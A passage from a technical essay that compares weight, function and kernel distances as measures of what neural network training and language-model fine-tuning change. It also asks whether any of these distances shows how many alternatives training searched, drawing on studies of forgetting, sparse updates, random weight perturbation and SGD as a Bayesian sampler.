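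Vyas and colleagues trained the networks and the kernels with the same optimizer, so the optimizer can't explain the gap they found. A feature can also be available in an infinite list and still take far more examples to pick out. But Sernau's argument does show that a small kernel distance is no better proof of a narrow search than a small Euclidean distance is.

### Rescaling changes the kernel too

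The kernel avoids one problem with Euclidean distance. It sums over all the weights, so reordering the neurons has no effect on it. But it depends on how each neuron divides its scale between incoming and outgoing weights. For positive inputs, the neuron a·ReLU(wx) outputs awx, and the derivatives with respect to a and w are wx and ax, so

K(x, x′) = (a² + w²) · xx′

Rescaling (w, a) from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) raises the kernel from 2xx′ to about 10,000xx′ without changing the function. This doesn't affect kernel distance, because only the kernel's size has changed. With several neurons, rescaling them by different amounts also changes the kernel's shape. The table again uses the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose kernel matrix has zeros off the diagonal.

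| Change | Outputs at 1 and −1 | Diagonal of the kernel matrix | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training triples one output | 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 0.11 |
| Training triples both outputs | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 0 |
| Rescaling one neuron by 100 | 1 and 1 | 10,000 and 2 | 0.29 |
| Rescaling both neurons by 100 | 1 and 1 | 10,000 and 10,000 | 0 |

Rescaling one neuron without changing any output gives a larger kernel distance than tripling an output. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for how gradients change under such rescaling. The rule implies that multiplying a weight by c divides its contribution to the kernel by c².

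A defender of the kernel can reply that this reflects a real difference, because rescaled copies of a network learn differently. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a neuron changes how fast its incoming weights turn relative to its outgoing ones. *Get rich quick* (2024) found that the balance between layers determines how much feature learning occurs in an exactly solvable minimal model. In non-linear networks, starting values that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning.

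The reply is convincing if we want to predict what a network will learn next, but it doesn't help us measure how far training has already moved the function. Within one run, small steps nearly preserve each neuron's balance, but weight decay can change it. If one neuron in the example starts at (2, 0.5) and weight decay brings it to (1, 1), the kernel distance is 0.06, even though the function is the same.

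*Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) makes the kernel unaffected by rescaling by measuring the response to proportional changes in the weights. This multiplies each derivative by its weight, so the single neuron's kernel becomes 2a²w²xx′, which is 2xx′ at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). But the new kernel no longer describes ordinary gradient descent, which behaves very differently at those two settings.

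### Looking at the hidden layers directly

We can also detect new features by looking at the hidden layers' responses directly, instead of inferring their changes from gradients. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) treat a layer's responses to all the images of one class as a cloud of points. They measure how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds using manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to keep the clouds separable after a random projection. For ten classes, the capacity is about 0.5 if they need 20 dimensions and about 1 if they need 10.

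Capacity depends mainly on the clouds' radius R, relative to the distance of their centres from zero, and on their effective dimension D:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

With R = 1 and D = 10, this gives a capacity of 0.2. Halving the dimension raises it to 0.4, while halving the radius instead raises it to 0.5. Two networks can therefore reach the same capacity with different combinations of radius and dimension.

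Chou and colleagues varied the output scale, as Chizat and colleagues had done, to make training more or less lazy. In two-layer networks, capacity distinguished the settings better than the relative Frobenius change in the weights did, and better than the alignment between the labels and either the tangent kernel or the hidden responses. Alignment measures how well a kernel matches the task, so the experiment did not test kernel distance from initialization. Chou and colleagues also assumed that the output scale gives the true amount of feature learning.

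Chou and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. Earlier studies had found that the weights change more if the initial weight matrix has low rank, and had interpreted this as richer learning. Chou and colleagues found that capacity also rose more in the low-rank networks, but only because it started lower. Low-rank and high-rank networks finished at about the same capacity. A large change may therefore mean that a network started with poor features, and any measure of distance from initialization has this problem.

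The hidden layers can also keep changing after the outputs have settled. When Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off quickly, but the clouds went through at least four stages. They shrank, then became more aligned with one another, then moved apart, and finally stabilized.

Distances and angles between hidden responses also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we multiply a layer's response vector by an invertible matrix D, and multiply the next layer's weight matrix by D⁻¹, the prediction stays the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network that recognizes digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden responses changed by 0.13 on average, and one or two of each response's ten nearest neighbours typically changed.

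Cain recommends measures that are less sensitive to such changes. Canonical correlation analysis finds the combinations of neurons in two networks whose responses correlate most strongly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of how similarly each network responds to each pair of inputs, after subtracting averages. Rotations don't affect CKA, but stretching some directions more than others can. Such stretching can also change manifold capacity, because it affects which differences remain after a random projection.

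### More feature learning is not always better

Even a perfect measure of how much the features changed would not show whether they improved. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. It defines the strength of feature learning as one minus the CKA between the initial and current tangent kernels, which is a centred version of kernel distance. It defines quality as the test error of the network's kernel predictor minus that of the trained network, so quality is high when the trained network generalizes better than the kernel predictor.

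They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, which contain nothing useful to learn. Strength did not distinguish the two for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but it seemed to for a fully connected network learning synthetic "staircase" functions, in which simple terms help the network learn more complex ones. With about 3,000 examples, strength rose for the correct labels but not for the shuffled ones. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but barely changed the test error.

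A measure based on the last hidden layer also failed to distinguish correct labels from shuffled ones. Chou and colleagues found that richer training does not always improve performance. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and fitted a new output layer to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes first improved as training became richer, then dropped sharply at the richest settings, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) likewise reports an image task on which richer training made performance worse.

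Göring and colleagues' results rule out kernel distance as a measure of feature quality. They count less against using it to measure how far training departs from its starting tangent space, because a network that memorizes shuffled labels may have to depart just as far as one that learns the true labels.

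## Which measure predicts what fine-tuning does to a language model

Weight, function and kernel distances measure different things, so a fair comparison needs an outcome that researchers can check independently. Fine-tuning provides several, because it starts from a model that can already do many tasks, and researchers can test the model's abilities before and after. It also usually moves the weights very little.

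Most of the evidence compares two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### What a model forgets

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure that predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new one. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming, and in the robot model by how well it could still open and close drawers.

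A model can always forget less by learning less, so the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new task as much but lost old abilities, most severely after training on mathematics. On the chemistry questions, supervised models with 7 and 14 billion weights had the same trade-off.

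To find out which measure accounts for this, the researchers switched to a small network that they could train about 500 times per method. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The digit task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image.

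Under this rule, equally accurate networks can be very different distances from the starting network. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. One fine-tuned network gives each even digit 0.198 and each odd digit 0.002. Another gives 0.982 to the digit 0 and 0.002 to each of the other nine. Both put 99 percent of their probability on even digits, but the KL divergence from the starting network is 0.14 for the first and 3.16 for the second.

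Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start ‖ fine-tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ start) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
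| Weights, Euclidean distance weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Hidden responses, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Hidden responses, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Share of weights changed, or rank of the change | no fit reported |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Plain Euclidean distance isn't on the list, but it probably wouldn't predict forgetting much better than the other weight measures. In a network of fixed size, Euclidean distance rises in proportion to the sum of absolute changes unless the changes become more or less concentrated in a few weights.

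The Fisher-weighted distance had an advantage over KL because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task. When the weights move very little, this distance should approximate the change in predictions on the old task, so its R² of 0.58 suggests that many runs moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold. The L2 distance between outputs did no better. Comparing functions was therefore not enough to predict the effects of fine-tuning well, and the choice of function distance mattered about as much as the choice between weights and functions.

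They then tested KL by intervening on it. For each image, they calculated which distribution over correct labels was closest to the starting network's predictions. In the example above, this distribution gives each even digit a probability of 0.2. Supervised training on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a network that had gone through reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. These two runs are better evidence than the fitted curves because they show that supervised training can avoid forgetting if its labels keep the network's predictions close to where they started.

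For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report a fit only for KL, with an R² of 0.71. They also compared hidden responses to Wikipedia paragraphs after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had reached similar accuracy. On a local version of centred kernel alignment, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Hidden responses can therefore distinguish the two methods in a language model, even though they predicted forgetting poorly across hundreds of runs of the small network.

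### A weaker relation in other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but their results support KL less strongly. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks and on one mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

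One comparison covered two of the smaller models and three training methods: reinforcement learning, supervised training on a larger model's answers, and supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for only 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

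Reinforcement learning still had the smallest KL and the smallest loss of accuracy for each model and task. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL caused more forgetting in only two of the six cases. For example, Qwen lost 14.0 points on general knowledge when it trained on its own answers, with a KL of 3.0, and 11.9 points when it trained on the larger model's answers, with a KL of 9.2.

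Part of the disagreement comes from combining tasks with very different KL scales. The supervised runs on Countdown had KL values of about 800 to 1,250, while no supervised run on the other tasks exceeded 62. Llama reached a KL of 71 on Countdown through reinforcement learning, higher than in any supervised run on instructions or general knowledge, yet it forgot nothing. Replacing KL with its logarithm raises the correlation across the 18 runs to about 0.62.

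Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve to many runs of one language model, whereas Chen and colleagues calculated a straight-line correlation from 18 runs of two models. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, which adds noise. Their safety scores may depend on the content of the training answers as well as on how far the predictions moved.

The tangent kernel suggests a reason why one curve might not fit every task. A larger change on the new task will usually cause a larger change on the old ones, but how much larger depends on how similar the gradients of the two tasks are. The same KL on chemistry and on Countdown could therefore cause different amounts of forgetting, though neither team tested this.

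The two teams do agree that reinforcement learning forgets less because the model trains on answers it currently gives. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong answers, so that the model learned only from its own correct ones, it still forgot little. Chen and colleagues found that removing the explicit KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama trained on instructions. They also found that supervised training caused only mild forgetting if the model wrote new answers to train on at the start of every epoch.

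Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If a model generates answers and keeps only the correct ones, the kept answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own. They prove that repeating this leads to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, but the proof assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks.

### Few weights seem to change

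Reinforcement learning looks very local if we count the weights it changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same, versus 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

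Two weights counted as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, and the share of unchanged weights can depend heavily on this threshold. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, the share fell from 96 to 72 percent in one model and from 81 to 52 percent in another, but barely changed in a third.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the remaining unchanged weights in their own experiments to limited numerical precision. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 rounds back to the original value. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in some runs. At that rate, with an optimizer like Adam, such a weight would need to move in one direction for about 120 steps before its stored value changed, even if a more precise copy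 kept track of the small steps. Without that copy, rounding would erase every step.

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed the same, but no weights stayed unchanged. So the share of changed weights can't explain what reinforcement learning did to those models. But precision doesn't explain why the changes were so small.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse updates mainly to training data that resemble the model's own output. In one case, supervised training on answers the model had written itself left 91 percent of weights unchanged. DPO, a preference-learning method, left 81 percent unchanged when the data were similar to the model's output and about 7 percent when they were not. The two explanations are compatible, because training on familiar data makes only small corrections to the weights, and bfloat16 rounds many small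 corrections to zero.

Geometry might still determine which weights change. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. But rounding would also produce some overlap, because whether a change survives rounding depends on the weight's starting size, and both runs start from the same model.

Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained models while freezing every weight outside the changed set. The retrained models matched ordinarily trained ones on 94 percent of weights for DPO, and on all of them when weights within 0.0001 of each other counted as equal. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many weights in the untrained starting model might pass the same test. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight typically needs 200 steps in one direction to move 0.0001.

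None of this shows that the updates were confined to a small part of weight space. The matrices of weight changes had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, so they acted in almost every direction to some extent. But high rank is little evidence about training, because random changes to just 1 percent of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would almost always have full rank. We also can't tell from the rank whether a few directions were much stronger than the rest.

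A sparse update can also move a model as far in weight space as a dense one. If 20 percent of 7 billion weights each move by 0.0001, the distance is 3.7, about the same as if all 7 billion each move by 0.000045. The number of changed weights doesn't limit how much the function can change either, because changing just one of the super weights described earlier can ruin a model.

### Random changes near a pretrained model

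In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) examined the region around pretrained models without any training. They added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, then counted how many of 500 altered copies did at least as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown.

| Number of weights | Euclidean distance moved | At least as good on GSM8K | At least as good on Countdown |
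|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | about 110 | 0% | 8% |
| 32 billion | about 890 | 64% | 60% |

Each distance is 0.005 times the square root of the number of weights. The larger model moved eight times as far and was much less likely to get worse. The share of copies that improved by a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size.

Whether these copies are "near" the original depends on the measure. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with typical weights of 0.016, this noise would change the matrix by about 32 percent in relative Frobenius norm. But the noise's typical component along any single direction is only 0.005, regardless of model size. Almost all of the distance is in directions unrelated to a given task.

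Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes thousands of copies of a model with random changes to the weights, tests them on a few hundred examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. The vote gave it an advantage, though. On Countdown, reinforcement learning also improved when the final answer was chosen by a vote over 50 answers, and a single RandOpt copy did substantially worse than the group.

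For these comparisons, RandOpt used noise between 0.001 and 0.003 per weight. GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison, used a learning rate of 0.000001 for 200 iterations. If each iteration took one step, a typical weight could move by at most about 0.0002, so the random copies moved at least 5 to 15 times as far as the GRPO models, without any sequence of training steps. Ranking the methods by distance from initialization would be a poor guide to how much either one improved the model.

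Some of the improvements were also shallow. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy to 86.7 percent. Of that gain, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had answered wrongly.

The altered copies seemed to have different strengths. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and found that the rankings agreed less in larger models. They interpret this as evidence that the copies are specialists. Measurement noise could contribute to the disagreement, because random errors in the accuracy scores also make rankings differ, especially when the true differences between copies are small.

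A smaller experiment shows more clearly that the variety of functions within a given radius depends on what the network has already learned. Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves, then added noise of 0.002 per weight to these and to an untrained network. The noise hardly changed the untrained network's predictions. Almost every noisy copy of a network trained only on straight lines continued a line correctly. Copies of a network trained on lines, waves and several other shapes continued the same curve in many different ways, and some fitted it much better than the original did.

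This weakens the case for inferring a narrow range of options from a short distance, at least for fine-tuning. A large pretrained model has many useful alternatives that are close by in some senses, and we can't work out how many from the distance.

Repeating the search can also move a model beyond the neighbourhood where it started. In July 2026, MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* trained a single model to imitate the best randomly changed copies, searched around that model, and repeated the cycle four times. The open model OLMo-3-7B reached 92.9 percent on GSM8K this way, while a method that combines random changes into successive steps stayed below 89 percent with the same computation.

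### Does fine-tuning follow the linearized model?

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether the tangent kernel describes fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. The kernel often did when they presented the task as filling in a missing word. For example, to classify a film review, the model could predict whether "great" or "terrible" fits after "It was".

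The wording matters because it lets the model use what it learned about language in pretraining. Its initial error is then smaller than it would be with a new output layer trained from scratch. This agrees with Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ, which shrinks as the initial error shrinks. A smaller κ predicts lazier training.

The newer kernel studies of fine-tuning described earlier give less direct evidence for the same conclusion, and none of them shows that training stays close to linear over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

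The random copies provide a rough check of linearity at a larger distance. Every random change is as likely as its opposite. If accuracy were linear in the weights, one change in each pair would help and the other would hurt, so about half of the copies would do at least as well as the original. In the model with 0.5 billion weights, none did on GSM8K, so its accuracy is far from linear over that distance. The outputs could still be closer to linear, because accuracy depends only on whether the final answer is right, and a small change in the probability of one word can change everything the model writes afterwards.

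Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test kernel distance, so we don't know whether it would have predicted forgetting better than KL divergence did.

### How well each measure did

| Study | Measure | Outcome | How well it predicted the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, small network | KL from the start, on the new task | Forgetting | Very well: R² of 0.96 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, small network | Three sizes of weight change | Forgetting | Weakly to moderately: R² of 0.34 to 0.58 |
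| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | KL from the start, on the new task | Forgetting | Fairly well: R² of 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues | KL from the start, on the new task | Forgetting | Moderately: correlation of 0.52 across tasks |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Similarity of the data to the model's own output | Share of weights changed | Well in the cases compared, but no fitted curve |
| Gan and Isola | Number of weights, at fixed noise per weight | Share of random copies at least as good as the original | Rose with size, from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown |
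| Malladi and colleagues | Tangent kernel of the pretrained model | Course of fine-tuning | Often well when the task was to fill in a missing word |

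## Whether distance of any kind shows how many alternatives were searched

In the fine-tuning experiments, KL divergence predicted forgetting better than any weight measure did. But the breadth of search depends on where else training could have ended, which even a perfect measure of how far training moved the network would not show.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's forum post *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two ways of hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. In selection, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and keeps only its final choice. In control, a process steers a single course. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its flight but can't go back and try another route.

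We can judge a selection process by comparing its result with a randomly chosen option, because the options are available to sample. The alternatives to a missile's flight never happened, so we have to decide which flights were possible before we can count them.

Demski places SGD firmly on the selection side, and *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* calls gradient descent a central example of a process that evaluates candidates before returning the best one. This is reasonable, since people usually care only about the final network and can restart a run that goes wrong. But Demski also observes that an efficient search has to choose what to evaluate next, and that this choice resembles control because every evaluation uses up computation. We could therefore count either the settings a training run evaluated or the settings it could have reached, and the two numbers can be very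 different.

### Eight steps or 10^20 grid points

David Manheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, compares gradient descent with a grid search, which evaluates the loss at every point of a regular grid. Gradient descent can find a point that a grid search would find only with an extremely fine grid, and it does so without ranking all the points in between.

Suppose a model has ten weights between 0 and 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the weights and their best values. A grid search that tries 100 values per weight compares 100^10 = 10^20 points, and the best of them can lie within 0.005 of the best value for every weight. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 halves every error at each step, so it gets that close in eight steps. Both methods end in nearly the same place, so they end at nearly the same distance from any starting point,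 even though grid search compared 10^20 points and gradient descent visited eight.

Some people measure optimization in bits, where picking the best of 2ⁿ random points counts as n bits. On this scale, the grid search scores about 66 bits. Gradient descent scores 3 bits if we count the points it visited, and about 66 if we measure how rare its result is among random points. In a comment under Manheim's post, Demski argued that the rarity of the result still basically makes sense as a measure, although it doesn't make sense to picture optimization as random search. Manheim was less satisfied, because a search can narrow in precisely on one region and miss a far better one elsewhere.

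Rarity is the more useful count for training because an inefficient method doesn't score higher just by visiting more points. But measuring rarity requires a distribution of random points to compare with, and distance from initialization doesn't provide one.

### Every labeling within a tiny ball

A very short distance can be enough to reach an enormous number of functions. To see this, take a linearized model whose initial output is zero, and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output on the n training examples. Moving the weights by Δ changes the outputs by JΔ, so fitting a list of labels y means solving

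JΔ = y

The tangent kernel matrix on these examples is K = JJᵀ. If K has no zero eigenvalues, the shortest solution is Δ = JᵀK⁻¹y, and gradient descent on the squared loss converges to it, because every step is a combination of the rows of J. Its squared length is

‖Δ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹ J Jᵀ K⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y

The largest eigenvalue of K⁻¹ is 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Therefore

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖y‖ / √λ

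With 1,000 examples and labels of plus or minus 1, ‖y‖ is √1,000, or about 31.6, and there are 2^1000 possible labelings, or about 10^301. If λ is 1,000,000, each labeling can be fit by weights within 31.6/1,000, or about 0.032, of the initialization.

So many solutions fit in such a small ball because the ball has at least 1,000 dimensions. If all the eigenvalues of K equal 1,000,000, each label requires a movement of 0.001 in its own direction, forwards for +1 and backwards for −1. The solutions are then the corners of a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of 0.002. All the corners are the same distance from the centre, about 0.032, so measuring that distance would not show which labeling the model had fitted.

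The radius is also arbitrary. Multiplying the model's output by 1,000 multiplies the kernel by 1,000,000 and shortens every solution by a factor of 1,000, but the fitted functions stay the same. With λ = 1, the same 2^1000 functions would lie within a radius of 31.6 instead of 0.032.

A real network can match this if it stays close to its linearized model inside the ball. Its search is then wide in one respect and narrow in another. It can fit any labels, but its output on a new input x is always a sum of the form

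f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

The labels determine the numbers c₁ to cₙ, while the initialization and the training inputs fix the functions K(x, xᵢ). All 2^1000 solutions are therefore combinations of the same 1,000 functions. The claim that training in large networks searches only the tangent space can be correct about which functions are combined, but it does not imply that there are few candidates.

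Before counting alternatives, we have to say whether we mean what else training on this dataset could have produced or what the model could have learned from other data. Training receives only one set of labels, so other labelings count as alternatives only for the second question. To answer the first, we keep the labels fixed and vary the initialization or the order of the examples.

### Long paths that consider nothing new

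Training can also move the weights a long way without trying another function. Suppose a network's first layer has a million weights attached to pixels that are black in every image, so their input is always zero. The loss gradient for these weights is zero, but weight decay still shrinks them. If each starts at plus or minus 0.02 and ends near zero, together they move a distance of about √1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20. This movement never changes the network's output on such images.

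These weights are also a problem for a measure that Charlie Steiner proposed in a comment under Manheim's post. Trained weights follow a narrower distribution than random ones, and Steiner suggested using the amount of narrowing to measure optimization. Manheim replied that entropies from different types of optimization aren't comparable. The distribution can also narrow without any selection among alternatives. If weight decay shrinks the million weights to 1 percent of their initial spread, the distribution narrows by 6.6 bits per weight, or 6.6 million bits in total.

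We can avoid both problems by counting functions instead of weights.

### How often training finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked how often training reaches each function, and how often random sampling would reach it. Random sampling here means drawing all the weights at random, discarding the network unless it classifies every training example correctly, and repeating. If P(f) is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the function f, and P(S) is the probability that it fits the training set S, then a function that fits S turns up with probability

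P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

In the main experiment, the team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They did this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run at the first epoch with no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images. That allows 2^100, or about 10^30, functions, and the team expected a network of this size to be able to express all of them.

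The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of both the runs and the random samples, and each function's probability in the runs was typically within a factor of ten of its probability in the samples. If all 10^30 functions had been equally likely, a million runs would almost certainly have produced a million different ones.

This number comes much closer to measuring the breadth of search than any distance does, because it concerns the functions that training could have reached. But the estimate of "a few tens" depends on using 100 images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the effective number of outcomes should multiply as we add images. If there are effectively 30 outcomes on 100 images, there would be about 30^10, or 6 × 10^14, on 1,000 images.

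Random sampling also gives a count in the sense of selection, because it takes 1/P(S) draws on average to find one network that fits the training set. If P(S) were 2^−1000, training would find in thousands of steps a network that random sampling would need about 10^301 draws to find. Where the two methods produce the same mix of functions, it makes sense to describe training as choosing one network out of 1/P(S).

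The experiment also included the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network. Every function the kernel produced appeared in the SGD runs too, but those functions accounted for only 65.8 percent of the runs, even though the team drew ten times as many samples from the kernel. Lazy training therefore seems to reach a smaller range of functions than ordinary training on the same labels, although it could fit any labels. Mingard and colleagues did not find the cause but suggested that the infinitely small learning rate in the kernel theory might be responsible.

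### When training and random sampling disagree

The agreement broke down when the team replaced 20 percent of the training labels with random ones and used 50 test images.

| Training labels | Average test error after training | Average test error of random samples | Share of training runs whose function random sampling also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% |
| 20% randomized | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

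With noisy labels, training still found nearly all the functions that were most common in the random samples, but three quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared in those samples, so training ranged more widely than expected from random sampling. Mingard and colleagues think the two methods agree only if some functions are vastly more probable than others, because such differences in probability outweigh the details of the optimizer. Noisy labels make these differences smaller.

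The optimizer had some influence even with correct labels. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered the error to 2.14 percent and made the probabilities of the most common functions much like those at a batch size of 128. This evidence, which comes from the functions that training found, fits Hoffer and colleagues' view that large batches do worse because of the other training settings people use with them.

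*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier paper, also found that two variants of SGD reached functions about as often as random sampling did. The experiment used Boolean functions, which turn a short string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The paper mentions possible evidence that SGD sometimes differs from random sampling.

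Critics doubt that the agreement will hold on harder tasks. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a formula that gives the distribution of functions in infinitely wide random networks, because drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images would take far too long. At infinite width, fitting the data leaves every layer except the last distributed as it was at initialization, so randomly sampled networks learn no features. SGD can still learn features at that width if the network is scaled suitably. SGD and random sampling should therefore give different results on tasks where learned features matter, and a binary digit task may be too easy to show the difference.

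Defenders reply that finite-width networks can also be sampled at random. If a network is so narrow that it can barely express the right function, any random draw that fits the data must have useful early layers. On this view, features let a network be small but don't by themselves make it generalize better. They admit this is a conjecture until someone compares finite networks sampled at random with the same networks trained by SGD.

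The critics have the stronger case on tasks like Vyas and colleagues' dogs-and-horses task, where the infinite-width tangent kernel needed much more data than the network did. The comparison is indirect, though, because that kernel isn't the Gaussian process Mingard and colleagues used.

A comment under *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* raises a different problem, which is that random networks may not often compute every simple function, even if every function they often compute is simple. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* gives the example of a rule that outputs 0 if an image has an even number of black pixels and 1 otherwise. A very short program can compute this rule, but random networks might almost never do so. A count based on random sampling would then practically exclude it from the candidates.

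### The choice of prior

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, point out that P(f) doesn't change when we rescale a trained network, because it is a total over all the weight settings that compute f, whichever of them training reached. They found that log P(f) predicted test error more reliably than measures of flatness, and that it still predicted test error after a rescaling that made the flatness measures unreliable.

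Weight coordinates still matter through the prior, the distribution we draw the random weights from. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and one bias b, and answers "yes" to an input x if wx + b is positive. It can label the inputs 1 and −1 in four ways. If w and b are drawn independently from bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations 1 and s, the classifier gives both inputs the same answer with probability (2/π)·arctan(s), which is the probability that b is larger in size than w.

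| Standard deviation of the bias | Probability of the same answer for both inputs | Probability of different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% |

The classifier can compute the same four labelings in every row. Drawing b with a standard deviation of 10 has the same effect as writing the bias as 10b′ and drawing b′ with a standard deviation of 1, so choosing a prior partly means choosing units for the weights.

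This is a milder problem than the one with Euclidean distance. The distribution people use to initialize a network is a natural prior, and Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable changes to it barely affected P(f), at least in ReLU networks. The choice of prior is less obvious for a fine-tuned model, because using random initialization as the prior would count everything learned in pretraining as part of the search. Gan and Isola randomly changed the weights of pretrained models, which amounts to sampling from a prior centred on the pretrained weights, but the share of good copies they found applies only to the noise level they chose.

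### The volume around one trained network

Adding up every setting of the weights that computes a given function is impossible for a large network. It is more practical to start from one trained network and estimate how much of the weight space around it behaves in nearly the same way. Scherlis and Belrose estimate this quantity, called the local volume, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). The smaller the local volume is under a given prior, the more random draws from that prior we would need to land in that region.

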